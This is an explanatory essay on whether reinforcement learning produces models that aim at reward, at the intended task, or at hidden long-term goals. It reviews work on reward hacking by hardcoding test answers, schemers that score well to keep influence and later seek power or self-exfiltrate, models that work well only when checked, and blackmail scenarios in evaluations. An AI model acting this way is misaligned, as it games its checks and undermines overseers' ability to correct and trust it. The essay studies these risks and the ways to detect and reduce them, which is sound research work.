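Even if the model explores widely, training may fail to reach a better-scoring motive, because it has to get there by small steps. Turner compares arguments from selection to the reasoning of a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. The gunsmith thinks that wolves with sniper rifles would have far more offspring than other wolves, so wolves will eventually evolve rifles. Rifles would indeed help wolves reproduce, but no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, there might be a parameter setting that needs no further correction, as Ruthenis supposes, but no path to it from the present model.

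Carlsmith uses an example from Hubinger to consider what a path would require. A model wants gold coins within the current episode (one attempt at a task). Training turns it into a model that wants gold coins over all time, which then scores well in order to survive and collect more coins later. Described in English, this change is simple, because it only removes the time limit. But gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes. If caring about the next hour, and then the next day, brings no extra reward, nothing pushes the model toward caring about all time. Carlsmith thinks this is a fairly strong objection, but he doesn't think it rules the change out. A network has so many parameters that training may "find a way" around obstacles that look impassable when we imagine only a few dimensions.

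The motives a model starts with also affect how training changes it. Suppose a model rewarded for gold coins has come to want round gold things, and so loses some reward. Training could fix this by making the model care about reward, but correcting its idea of what to collect might take less work. Carlsmith thinks the second change is at least a serious alternative, because earlier training has already pushed the model toward the rewarded goal. So even when training removes a shortfall, it may do so by improving the motive the model already has.

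A comment under the 2022 post *Models don't get reward* describes another obstacle. Gradient descent tends to settle in wide regions where the loss is fairly low, and may miss isolated points where it is lower still. If two policies earn equal reward, but a slightly less competent version of one would do terribly, training is less likely to produce that one. Tampering with tests probably has this problem, since a clumsy attempt could break the program or alert the developers. But a model that flatters a little awkwardly may still earn more reward than one that doesn't flatter at all, so this obstacle gives little protection against the ordinary sort of manipulation that Cotra expects.

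### Why the better score might win anyway

In a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano agreed that gradient descent generally won't find the best possible policy, but asked why it would fail specifically by not producing a model that seeks reward. He argued that if a model understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select for seeking reward over time. He considers a lower loss a strong initial reason to expect one model over another, though he said this was not a theorem and the mathematics of a particular case might be more complicated.

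Christiano also questioned whether a model must already think about reward before training can strengthen such thoughts. GPT-3, an early large language model, started with random parameters that did not represent the meanings of words. If training could strengthen only what was already there, it is hard to see how the model could have learned to use meanings rather than only statistical associations. Training might similarly produce thoughts about reward in a model that began without them.

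Turner replied that next-token prediction is a special case, because its gradient leads directly toward the right answer. Turner also thought that tasks require some concepts more than others. An agent that learns to leave a maze must distinguish exits from walls, but it has no comparable need to represent the computer memory that stores its reward.

Christiano responded to the exploration problem by arguing that ordinary tasks already separate reward from task completion, unless developers grade with extraordinary care. A model can discover that raters like confident answers without stumbling on a 300-step glitch. Like Cotra's argument, this works for frequent errors that a model can exploit by slightly changing what it already does, but much less well for rare opportunities or elaborate schemes.

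Even when errors are frequent, rewarding certain actions more doesn't guarantee that a model will develop a general motive to seek reward. Christiano acknowledged in a later discussion that optimizing for reward might not do much better than "various soups of heuristics". He wrote that if the difference is small, we can't strongly predict which one training will produce without going into uncertain details.

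### How much selection an abstract goal needs

That later discussion began when the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized Cotra's report. Ngo agreed that training puts some pressure on models to aim at reward, since it reinforces rewarded behaviour. But he asked how much selection it takes for a model to learn a goal that has only an abstract connection to its training data, when goals with a more concrete connection are available. A model's input while it works is text or video, and usually doesn't include its reward. Ngo compared reward to genes, because it was easier for evolution to make people care about their children, whom they can see, than about their genes.

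Ngo allowed that a model might come to aim at reward if training went on for long enough, but he suspected that superhuman systems would exist before then, with whatever goals they had learned earlier. While a model still has many easier improvements to make, how easy a goal is to learn may matter more than a slight advantage in score.

Another participant added that reward arrives after the model has acted. A coin or a finish line is in view when the model decides what to do, so training can easily connect it with the decision. If the model develops a strong motive to get coins before it learns to predict reward accurately, perfect reward prediction may come too late to replace that motive.

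Christiano was not convinced that reward is especially hard to learn about, since some training methods teach networks to predict it directly. He described a chain that runs from doing the task, to people thinking the model did the task, to a high reward, to the update that follows. Wherever these links diverge, a model motivated by a later one will outscore a model motivated only by doing the task. If the better-scoring model also isn't very complicated, he thought, more of the burden of proof falls on people who doubt that training will find it.

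The comparison with evolution also has a weakness that Ngo's critics could use. As Carlsmith observes, people had no concept of genetic fitness for most of human history, so evolution could hardly have made them aim at it. A language model, by contrast, may know what a reward is before reinforcement learning starts. But knowing the concept doesn't give it a reason to care about reward, and people who learn about genetic fitness today rarely make it their aim.

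In the programming example, the answer probably depends on whether the model can see the tests. If it can, the requirement to return a wrong total is as concrete and visible as the bug report, and Ngo's argument gives little reason to expect the model to aim at the task instead. If it can't, it has to infer how someone will score its patch, and the bug report is much easier to aim at.

The participants disagreed less in their estimates than in their arguments. Cotra gave a roughly 50% chance that a model would care about some version of reward. Christiano gave about even odds that models would come to aim at reward before they were capable enough to take over human work on AI alignment. In a separate discussion, Turner gave a 2–5% chance that agents would base their decisions mainly on reward or something very close to it, but about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least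 somewhat for its own sake. Turner's two estimates are compatible because a model could care somewhat about reward and still do most things for other reasons.

### Slack and the hope for good motives

If Turner is right that training leaves a good deal of slack, a model could stay honest even though its raters sometimes reward misleading answers. In *On “slack” in training*, Carlsmith warns that taking reassurance from this looks like wishful thinking, because greater uncertainty about a model's goals is not evidence that it has the goals we want.

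In the programming example, a required average of 0.95 allows both the task-aiming model, at 0.98, and a model that averages 0.96 because it sometimes pads its code to look impressive. Slack also leaves more room for a dangerous sequence that Carlsmith describes elsewhere in his report, in which a model becomes situationally aware but doesn't immediately turn to seeking reward. It keeps an imperfect goal, thinks further about what it wants, and settles on something ambitious and long-term. With less slack, training would be more likely to change the imperfect goal before the model did this thinking.

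Carlsmith tentatively prefers less slack because we could then be more confident about what kind of model training will produce. The case for this preference depends on the quality of the training signal. If the grading is accurate, less slack removes unintended motives and leaves the intended one. If 20 of 1,000 tests can be passed only with wrong answers, less slack removes the task-aiming model. We would be more confident about the result, but it would be a model that writes code to satisfy tests. That might still be preferable if developers can plan for a predictable fault more easily than for an unknown one.

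The slack left by training might favour good motives. Carlsmith mentions that a policy such as "just be honest" may be simpler or more natural than the alternatives, and that some people seem to settle on it even though honesty isn't always to their advantage. An honest model doesn't need to keep track of what each rater might fail to notice, which could make honesty easier to learn than selective deception. But "agree with the user" is also a simple policy that scores a little below the maximum. Slack would favour good motives only if something in the prior favoured honesty over other simple policies like this one.

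## The case that other motives score exactly as well

Turner's objection depends on real training stopping short of the best score. Mallen and Shlegeris hold that several quite different motives tie for the best score. If they are right, even training with no slack would not determine which of those motives a model ends up with.

A model that wants anything gold scores as well as one that wants coins, but only until the developers add a gold cupcake. Carlsmith also counts reward as a "max reward" goal, whether the model wants it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Most of the ties that interest Mallen and Shlegeris are harder to break, because a model that understands its training and has a reason to score well will take the rewarded action even when the cupcake is there.

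### A causal graph for a coding agent

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent in reinforcement learning. On each task, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, which is another network that rates the code. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the process as a graph of causes and effects, which in outline runs:

actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence after training → long-term consequences

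A motive is "fit" to the extent that the actions it recommends give that motive influence after training. Reward leads to influence through the training update, because the computations that the update strengthens have more effect on what the model does once people are using it.

To estimate a motive's fitness, we find its target on the graph and ask whether a model that pursued the target competently would also raise its own reward. We can often answer without working out the particular actions, but not always. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, it earns as much reward as a model that aims at reward. But if it can edit the file, it may do that instead, which won't change the reward that the update uses. The same motive can therefore tie for best in one training setup and fall behind in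 another.

### Three families that tie

Loss-aiming models tie for best because reward is the only route to influence in this graph. It is less clear what such a model would do after training, when there may be no reward to pursue. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably go on doing what training would have rewarded, either because developers might keep training it while people use it or because it might act on the chance that it is still in training. They consider this kind of model easier to control than some others, though not safe. Mallen's later *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) warns that these models would do good work only where somebody might check it, a serious fault in safety research, where results are hard to check. Their aims might also change during use, for example if one copy took up an ambitious goal and spread it to others through a shared memory.

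A model with long-term goals can score exactly as well as one that wants to minimize the loss, because scoring well helps it gain influence after training that it can use to achieve those goals. Researchers call a model that scores well for this reason a schemer. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has to keep its influence until it can make them, so during training it does whatever earns reward. Once training ends, it will probably seek power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal.

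Paul Christiano thought many long-term goals would lead a model to minimize its loss. Most of these goals are better served if the finished model still has them, so the model has a reason to get a low loss and keep gradient descent from changing them. He thought training could push toward either these goals or the few short-term goals that give a low loss, and that we would have to find out empirically which. He put the chance at perhaps 25% that the long-term goals would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

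A bundle of motives can score exactly as well as a motive to minimize the loss if its parts together cover every training situation. In the programming example, a model might want to fix each bug as described but also have a habit of returning whatever value will pass a visible test. The habit makes no difference on 980 tasks. On the 20 with faulty tests, it leads the model to return the wrong total needed to pass, so the model averages 1.00. Other parts of a bundle might be active only in certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model, trained by Anthropic researchers, that exploits its scoring when it writes code but behaves well in ordinary conversation. After training, some bundles would lead a model to seize power if it got the chance, while others would produce much the same behaviour as before. Researchers disagree about whether a bundle could still score as well if the training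 tasks became more varied.

It is almost trivially true that some bundle of motives scores exactly as well as wanting to minimize the loss. Mallen and Shlegeris define motives so broadly that we can describe any model as wanting, in each context, to do exactly what it does there, so for any behaviour that scores best, some bundle produces it. This refutes Ruthenis's strong conclusion, but it gives us no reason to expect training to produce that bundle. A tie matters in practice only if a model could plausibly acquire the rival motive.

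### Targets close to reward

The score also doesn't show exactly what a loss-aiming model is after. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward a plausible aim should find several similar aims plausible for the same reasons. Like reward, these aims are simple, apply in every training task, and don't require a model to reason about distant goals.

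One alternative is to care only about the current action. In basic reinforcement learning, the update strengthens the action at step *t* according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt. If a model takes 200 actions to write a patch that earns a reward of 1, and γ is 1, then every action has a return of 1. A model that cares only about the return on its current action will behave like one that cares about the reward for the whole attempt. If developers scored separate actions by separate standards, the two would behave differently, and training would favour the model that cares about each action's return. Mallen thinks that model might also be less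 dangerous, since nobody could take over the world in one action.

Another possibility is a model that wants to be used after release. It pursues reward in ordinary training because doing so leads to release. Developers could distinguish it from a model that wants reward with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency away, while a model that wants to be released should refuse.

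This weakens the case that aiming at reward ties for best. Developers test a model before releasing it, and often change the training and try again. If they discard models that fail honest tests, a model that aims strictly at reward is at a disadvantage to one that aims at being released. Mallen considers the second kind harder to detect and more likely to seek power eventually. A reward-aiming model might also refuse the offer out of distrust, so passing the test would be weak evidence that a model doesn't aim at reward.

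### Why the intended motive falls behind

A model that aims to do the task usually doesn't score exactly as well as one that aims to minimize the loss, because tests and reward models score some outputs incorrectly. Mallen and Shlegeris expect these errors to become harder to avoid as companies train models on more difficult tasks.

Training might correct this shortfall without replacing the motive, either by adding a small habit that covers the faulty cases, as in the bundle above, or by changing what the model believes. Suppose a task-aiming model loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. The update could make it want to satisfy the test, or it could make it believe that the developers want hardcoded answers. With that belief, the model would score as well as a loss-aiming one while still trying to do what people ask. The difference might appear only later, if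 the developers convinced the model that they didn't want hardcoded answers and it stopped giving them.

### Changing the reward or the instructions

Developers can reduce the gap by making rewards more accurate. In the programming example, repairing 15 of the 20 faulty tests raises the task-aiming model's average from 0.98 to 0.995, and repairing all 20 brings it to a tie at 1.00. Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest checking each change to training against measurements that the model never trains on, and ending training with high-quality examples of the intended behaviour.

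Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty tests in place and changes the instructions to fit the scoring, whereas developers would normally try to change the scoring to fit the task (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). During training, the developers might tell the coding model to satisfy the tests even if they are wrong. A model that tries to do what its users ask will then return the wrong total on the 20 faulty tasks and average 1.00. The developers leave this instruction out when they release the model, and hope the model will go back to returning correct totals.

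Both methods raise the intended motive's score without lowering any rival's. The loss-aiming model and the model that wants paperclips also average 1.00, whether the tests are accurate or the instructions permit the exploit. Similarly, Mallen and Shlegeris note that rewarding a model for good steps instead of good outcomes makes it less likely to aim at those outcomes. Long-term goals remain just as fit, because a model that wants to keep its influence will follow whatever standard the developers apply.

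Inoculation makes it possible to distinguish some of the tied motives afterwards. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests giving the model tasks without permission to exploit the tests and seeing whether it still does. If so, that is evidence of an unintended motive. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model with a long-term goal might behave well to avoid suspicion.

### What happened when researchers tried it

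Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on Qwen-2-7B, a small open model. They trained it to imitate Python solutions that all cheated by hardcoding the answer to the one test in the prompt. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after this training than before it. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

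The wording of the training instruction can matter a lot, however. In a separate experiment, the researchers used arithmetic problems to teach another small model to agree with users. Telling it in training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency much more than telling it to "respond" that way. All these experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples, without reward, so the results don't directly test what happens when different motives earn the same reward in reinforcement learning.

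*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by hardcoding the expected answers or ending the program before the tests ran. The prompt included hints about these exploits and, in the inoculated condition, a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable. A control condition used versions of the problems without the loopholes, which amounts to repairing the reward. Each condition had five training runs.

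Jose and Stastny then measured how badly the models behaved in other settings. An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios, and another model scored its behaviour on eight kinds of misconduct. One further test gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and another gave it a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Higher scores meant worse behaviour, and the average of the ten scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the uninoculated runs that learned the exploits. The inoculated models also learned the exploits, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned them.

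By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so nearly all the time, whether or not they had permission. Their rewards must have been nearly the same, yet they behaved differently outside training. This is good evidence for the behavioral selection model's central claim, that models with equal scores can have quite different motives. It is weaker evidence that the inoculated models had the intended motive, because a model aiming to minimize the loss might also have behaved well in the scenarios if it thought the scoring favoured that. The training also lasted only 24 steps and used one model and one kind of task.

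Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploiting tests as helpful to developers, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the permission in the prompt. The model spoke approvingly of exploits, even when challenged, but its misconduct scores after training were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any of the uninoculated runs. Apparently, a model can say an exploit is acceptable and still learn worse behavior from using it.

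Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in a similar experiment in 2026. When a reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the most misconduct on average, one of the researchers replied that low rates of misconduct and wide error bars made the inoculation results hard to interpret.

### Where the ties break

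The graph leaves out the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Carlsmith offers a rough calculation for a network that can perform about 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer takes ten steps to work out that it should score well, it uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. A model that aims at the task or at reward doesn't need those steps. If spending them on the task would improve its answers at all, the schemer no longer scores exactly as well.

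Long-term goals can also lead a model to refuse to do its best at safety research, try to copy itself out of the developers' control, or fall for a staged opportunity to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that a schemer falls short of maximal fitness to the extent that it does such things. A bundle may instead fall short because its parts lack the right relative strengths, or because it has no suitable habit for a new kind of task.

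Mallen and Shlegeris also say that their model would help little if training depends heavily on early accidents, such as a few penalties for a clumsy exploit that keep the AI from ever trying a subtler one. The motives that tie for best in the graph would all lead the AI to use the subtler exploit, so training might produce none of them.

Exact ties are therefore an idealization. More realistically, several motives would score very close to one another, so it matters again how much slack training leaves. If training can't correct a difference as small as the one made by a few extra steps of reasoning, the motives are tied for practical purposes.

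### What decides between tied motives

When motives score equally well, the prior determines which one the model gets, and people have proposed priors that favour each of them. The simplest argument for expecting schemers is that many more goals lead to scheming. A model could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time and score well as a means to any of them, while only a few short-term goals lead to the same score. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but doubts that counting goals is enough. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training might similarly favour one kind of motive even if there are more of another kind.

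Because there are so many possible long-term goals, one may also be especially simple to represent. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. He estimates that a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal could save no more than that. He expects the 0.1% of computation that a schemer uses for extra reasoning to matter more. He calls this a toy calculation, and it may not apply to models that can remember their conclusions instead of working them out again for every input.

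A long-term goal might also fade because nothing in training exercises it. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts their brain to make them stack better. They might end up caring about bricks, or about a different charity. A model that pursues reward only for the sake of paperclips could similarly lose interest in paperclips but keep pursuing reward. Its long-term goal could also drift from paperclips to staples without changing its score. If the model foresaw this, it would have less reason to score well, since doing so wouldn't protect its goal.

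The prior may also favour the intended motive. Developers describe it to the model at length, and pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about people who try to do what others ask of them. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that pretraining still substantially influences how current models behave after reinforcement learning. If more accurate rewards or inoculation can make the intended motive score as well as the others, the prior might be enough to make the model learn the intended one.

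## How often training tasks must tell two motives apart

Motives tie when every training situation rewards them equally. If even one situation rewards one of them more, the other has a gap, and its size depends on how often such situations arise and how much score is at stake in each. A *distinguishing situation* for two motives is a training situation in which they recommend actions that score differently. If a rival motive does as well as possible in all other situations, its gap is

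gap = α × c

where α is the share of training situations that distinguish the rival from the best-scoring behaviour, and c is the average score it loses in each of them. This is the earlier sum over environments without the terms that equal zero. The task-aiming coding model loses a full point on 20 of 1,000 tasks, so α is 0.02, c is 1 and the gap is 0.02. The candid model that loses 0.01 by not flattering its raters does so on every task, so α is 1, c is 0.01 and the gap is 0.01.

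This formula doesn't include the number of kinds of task. Suppose the developers of the coding model add 9,000 tasks in a dozen new programming languages, all with accurate tests. Training becomes much more varied, but the 20 faulty tasks now make up only 0.2% of it, and the task-aiming model's gap falls from 0.02 to 0.002. Ruthenis may be right that varied training eventually reaches environments where any substitute for the rewarded goal fails, but those environments put little pressure on the substitute if they are a tiny share of the total.

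### Variety that leaves out the relevant difference

An early experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for every attempt. The player starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The levels varied enough that an agent had to learn general skills instead of memorizing a route, but on every level, moving right to the end also meant reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

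Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so their experiments don't show how small the share could be and still help.

They also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Most of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere other than the exact corner, so α was high. The agent probably kept relying on the corner because c was low, since an agent that heads there ends up close to the cheese and wastes only a few steps.

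Longer attempts at the same task can produce situations that tell two motives apart. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps. An agent trained on attempts of that length learned to favour shields, and kept collecting them in longer games after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on attempts of 100 steps behaved correctly. Their attempts lasted long enough to reach the part of the game where collecting shields meant collecting fewer apples.

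Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was factually and logically correct, yet the models came to favour option A because of its position. Further training without this bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

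### Two theorems about rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how common distinguishing situations have to be. They call each complete version of an environment a level. In a maze game, a level fixes where the walls, the mouse and the cheese are. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its expected return V in a level is the total reward it can expect there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

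regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level, and π′ ranges over all possible policies. A policy's average regret over the training levels equals the gap.

The setup has an intended goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, as when the cheese is in that corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than an amount C below the best return for the intended goal. The share of distinguishing levels is α during training and a larger value, β, afterward. To allow for imperfect training, any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best counts as approximately optimal, and training might produce any such policy.

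Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training to maximize average return over a fixed mix of levels. It assumes returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then after training at least one approximately optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than β × C short of the best return for the intended goal.

The proof constructs such a policy. Let it pursue the proxy goal in every level, and wherever that goal permits a costly choice, let it make that choice. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, so

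gap ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the tolerance is 2%. A mouse that always goes to the corner then counts as approximately optimal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of later mazes, and the mouse falls more than 0.5 short of optimal each time by ignoring it, the mouse will fall more than 0.45 short on average.

The condition α ≤ ε is enough for this result but isn't necessary, because the proof allows for a loss of the full point in every distinguishing level. If the average loss in those levels is c, the policy qualifies as long as α × c ≤ ε. With α at 5% and c at 0.1, the gap is 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 1% even though α isn't. Training therefore may not rule out the proxy goal even when the share of distinguishing levels exceeds the tolerance.

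Theorem 2 concerns training for minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy's average regret is highest, and the goal is to find the policy for which this worst-case regret is lowest. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest attainable worst-case regret will be within ε of the best return on any mix of levels it is later given.

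This holds because the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, with zero regret. The lowest attainable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese in one maze in a million has an average regret of at most a millionth on the original mix, but the adversary can present that maze every time, however rare it was, and raise the regret to as much as 1.

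The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it weakens when a policy can't see everything relevant. If two mazes look identical but have the cheese in different places, no policy can be best in both, so some regret always remains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent reaches its bound on regret, the adversary offers only levels where the agent can't reduce its regret further. Learning then stagnates, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. A coding task would be such a level if its hidden test called a private method that the task doesn't name. A policy that happened to use the right name would pass, so the measured regret would stay high, but the model couldn't learn which name to use.

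### How rare was too rare in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three maze games. Each game mixed ordinary levels, where pursuing either goal led to much the same behaviour, with a chosen share of distinguishing levels. The researchers varied this share from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training, which they call domain randomization, drew new mazes from the fixed mix throughout.

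| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish it usually sits on | About 1% |

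Agents trained with smaller shares of distinguishing mazes than these were still competent. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing mazes they efficiently reached the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use.

Langosco and colleagues' 2% for CoinRun falls between these figures. Since the threshold differed by a factor of about ten among three similar mazes, no single percentage is likely to hold for other games, let alone for language models. The results make it harder to assume that a handful of informative examples will correct a goal. A run of Cheese in the Corner covered roughly 1.6 million mazes (about 6,100 rounds of 256). When 1% of them, or around 16,000, had the cheese placed at random, the agents still learned to go to the corner.

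Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1 if longer training lowers ε. The benefit faded when distinguishing levels were rarer. Even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

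Thresholds as high as 10% also limit how many proxy goals a training mix can rule out. If each proxy needed its own distinguishing levels, making up 10% of training, a mix could rule out at most ten proxies. Developers can do better with levels that separate the intended goal from many proxies at once. For example, a maze with the cheese in a random place separates reaching the cheese from heading for the corner, following the left wall, and going wherever the cheese was last time.

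### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The regret-based methods are meant to approximate the adversary in Theorem 2. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, samples mazes from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores up to 4,096 with the highest regret. It then trains the agent on the stored mazes. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to those mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the new versions in which the agent does badly.

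Both methods need an estimate of the best return possible in a maze. One estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze. The other was an exact calculation, which stands in for better estimates than developers can usually get.

In most cases these methods raised the share of distinguishing mazes in training far above their share in the original mix, and the agents generalized better as a result. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at an original share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact estimates did very well in all three games at every share above zero, including 0.001%. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, which prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes.

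Each of the other versions also failed when the share of mazes that tell the two motives apart fell below some level. A method that can only store mazes it has already encountered can make little use of a kind that almost never appears. Maps of one agent's performance also showed that it missed cheese in particular positions despite doing well elsewhere.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. The levels that distinguish the two motives have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return in them by luck. Its best past return was therefore a poor estimate of the best possible return, and ACCEL underestimated regret in those levels.

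A simpler method is to train on the levels with the lowest return, which doesn't require estimating the best possible return. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this method stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better in an impossible maze, so regret there is zero.

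### A coding model with three faulty tests

Suppose the coding model's developers repair 17 of the 20 faulty tests. Three tasks in 1,000 still have tests that pass only a wrong answer, so the task-aiming model's gap is now 0.003 × 1 = 0.003.

With a tolerance of 1%, Theorem 1 applies because the task-aiming model's gap of 0.003 is less than 0.01. The model counts as approximately optimal, and training might produce it. With a tolerance of 0.1%, its gap is three times the permitted amount. The developers would have to repair two more tests, leaving one in 1,000 broken, to reduce the gap to 0.001.

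This applies the theorem to a training signal with errors, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a correct reward. The arithmetic still works, because the proof holds for any reward function whose returns lie between 0 and 1. Passing the tests takes the place of the intended goal, and fixing the bug as described takes the place of the proxy. In the coding example, the rarity of tasks that distinguish the two lets the model the developers wanted survive training, whereas in the mazes it lets a policy that ignores the cheese survive.

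Regret-based training, which prevents a bad goal from surviving in the mazes, would remove a good one here. For tasks with a known solution, the best attainable score is 1, so a model's regret is how often it fails. A task-aiming model always fails the same three tasks, so the adversary would train it on them until it returned the wrong totals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods should treat the goal as uncertain in those cases. Such errors are a problem for regret-based training because it selects rare situations, where people are least likely to have checked the reward. Before developers use it on programming tasks, they need some way to tell whether the model fails a task because of its motive or because the test is wrong.

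### What audits of real tests can say about the share

The figure of 0.3% is invented, and published audits measure something slightly different. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each patch that passed to check that it behaved differently from the reference fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, a wrong patch passed the tests in 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

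Using these percentages as α and assuming a loss of one point each time would overstate the gap. A test that accepts a wrong patch will normally accept the reference fix too, so a task-aiming model that finds the fix loses no reward. It loses reward only where it can't fix the bug and a loss-aiming model could have cheated. Suppose 20% of tasks accept a cheat that the model can find. If a task-aiming model honestly solves 95% of those tasks, it loses an average of 0.05 points on each, and its gap is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If it solves only half of them, its gap is 0.1.

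The gap is therefore largest on tasks that are hard for the model to do but easy to fake. Such tasks are probably common in reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. A visible test that rejects correct solutions is worse for a model that aims to do the task, because that model fails the test even after fixing the bug.

Rajan also examined 873 attempts from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. Some of the wrong fixes in the first set look like deliberate exploitation. One skipped the exact path that the test checked, and another recognized the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Others look like ordinary errors, such as a program that loaded only 400 of the 589 components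 it should have. A task-aiming model would also make such errors and earn the same reward for them, so these rates are probably higher than the share of attempts in which the two motives differed. No human checked the reviewing model's judgements.

The difference between the two Claude models suggests that α depends on the model as well as on the tasks. If a model can't find a way to cheat a test, that test doesn't distinguish its motives. A more capable model will find cheats that a weaker one missed, so the same training set could contain more situations that distinguish its motives. But the more capable model will also fix more of the bugs honestly, which lowers c. These audits don't show which effect is larger.

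### A possible result need not be a likely one

Theorem 1 shows that some policy with the wrong goal is within the tolerance, but not that training will produce it. The policy that plays every maze perfectly is also within the tolerance, as are a great many others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they describe what is possible and don't model the biases that make one policy more likely than another.

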